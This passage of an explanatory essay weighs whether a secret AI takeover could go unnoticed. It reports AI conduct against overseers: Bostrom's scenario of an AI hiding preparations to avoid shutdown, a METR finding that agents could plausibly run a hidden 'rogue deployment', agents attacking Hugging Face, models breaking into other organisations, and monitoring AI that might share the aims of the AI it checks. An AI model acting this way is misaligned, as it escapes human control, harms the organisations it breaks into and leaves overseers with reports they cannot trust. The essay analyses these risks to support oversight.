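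Bostrom told Business Insider that people might enter the singularity without noticing, like a traveller crossing a black hole's event horizon. If so, Altman's claim that people are already past the event horizon is hard to check. A traveller could calculate the position of a real event horizon from the black hole's mass and work out when they crossed it. Nobody has an equivalent formula for AI, so anyone who says humanity has crossed is relying on a judgement about what people will still be able to do later.

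A takeover might also be hidden on purpose. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI prepares in secret because people could otherwise shut it down. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as a minimal deployment, which is very different from a world takeover. Still, it means that the lack of any observed takeover was already weaker evidence against one than it sounds.

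A normal-looking day is only weak evidence against a well-hidden takeover. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that one has happened, and a 90 per cent chance that the world would still look normal if it had. Seeing a normal world lowers the chance of a takeover only to about 0.9 per cent. Because the chance still falls, an ordinary day doesn't support the idea that a secret takeover has occurred.

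A hidden takeover is unlikely for now, given what is known about current systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages, and people traced the attack to them about a week after it ended. The agents also ran on a company's computers, and its staff could switch them off. But Anthropic's models broke into other organisations as early as April, and Anthropic did not disclose this until the end of July. A more capable system would probably leave fewer traces.

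Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development and to use AI to look for threats from both people and AI systems. This should help, because people could not read that many records. The company also warns in its prospectus that it may lose sight of some processes as it uses Claude to speed up its work. If the AI that checks the records shares the aims of the AI it is checking, a clean result would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so people need some checks that do not depend on either system.
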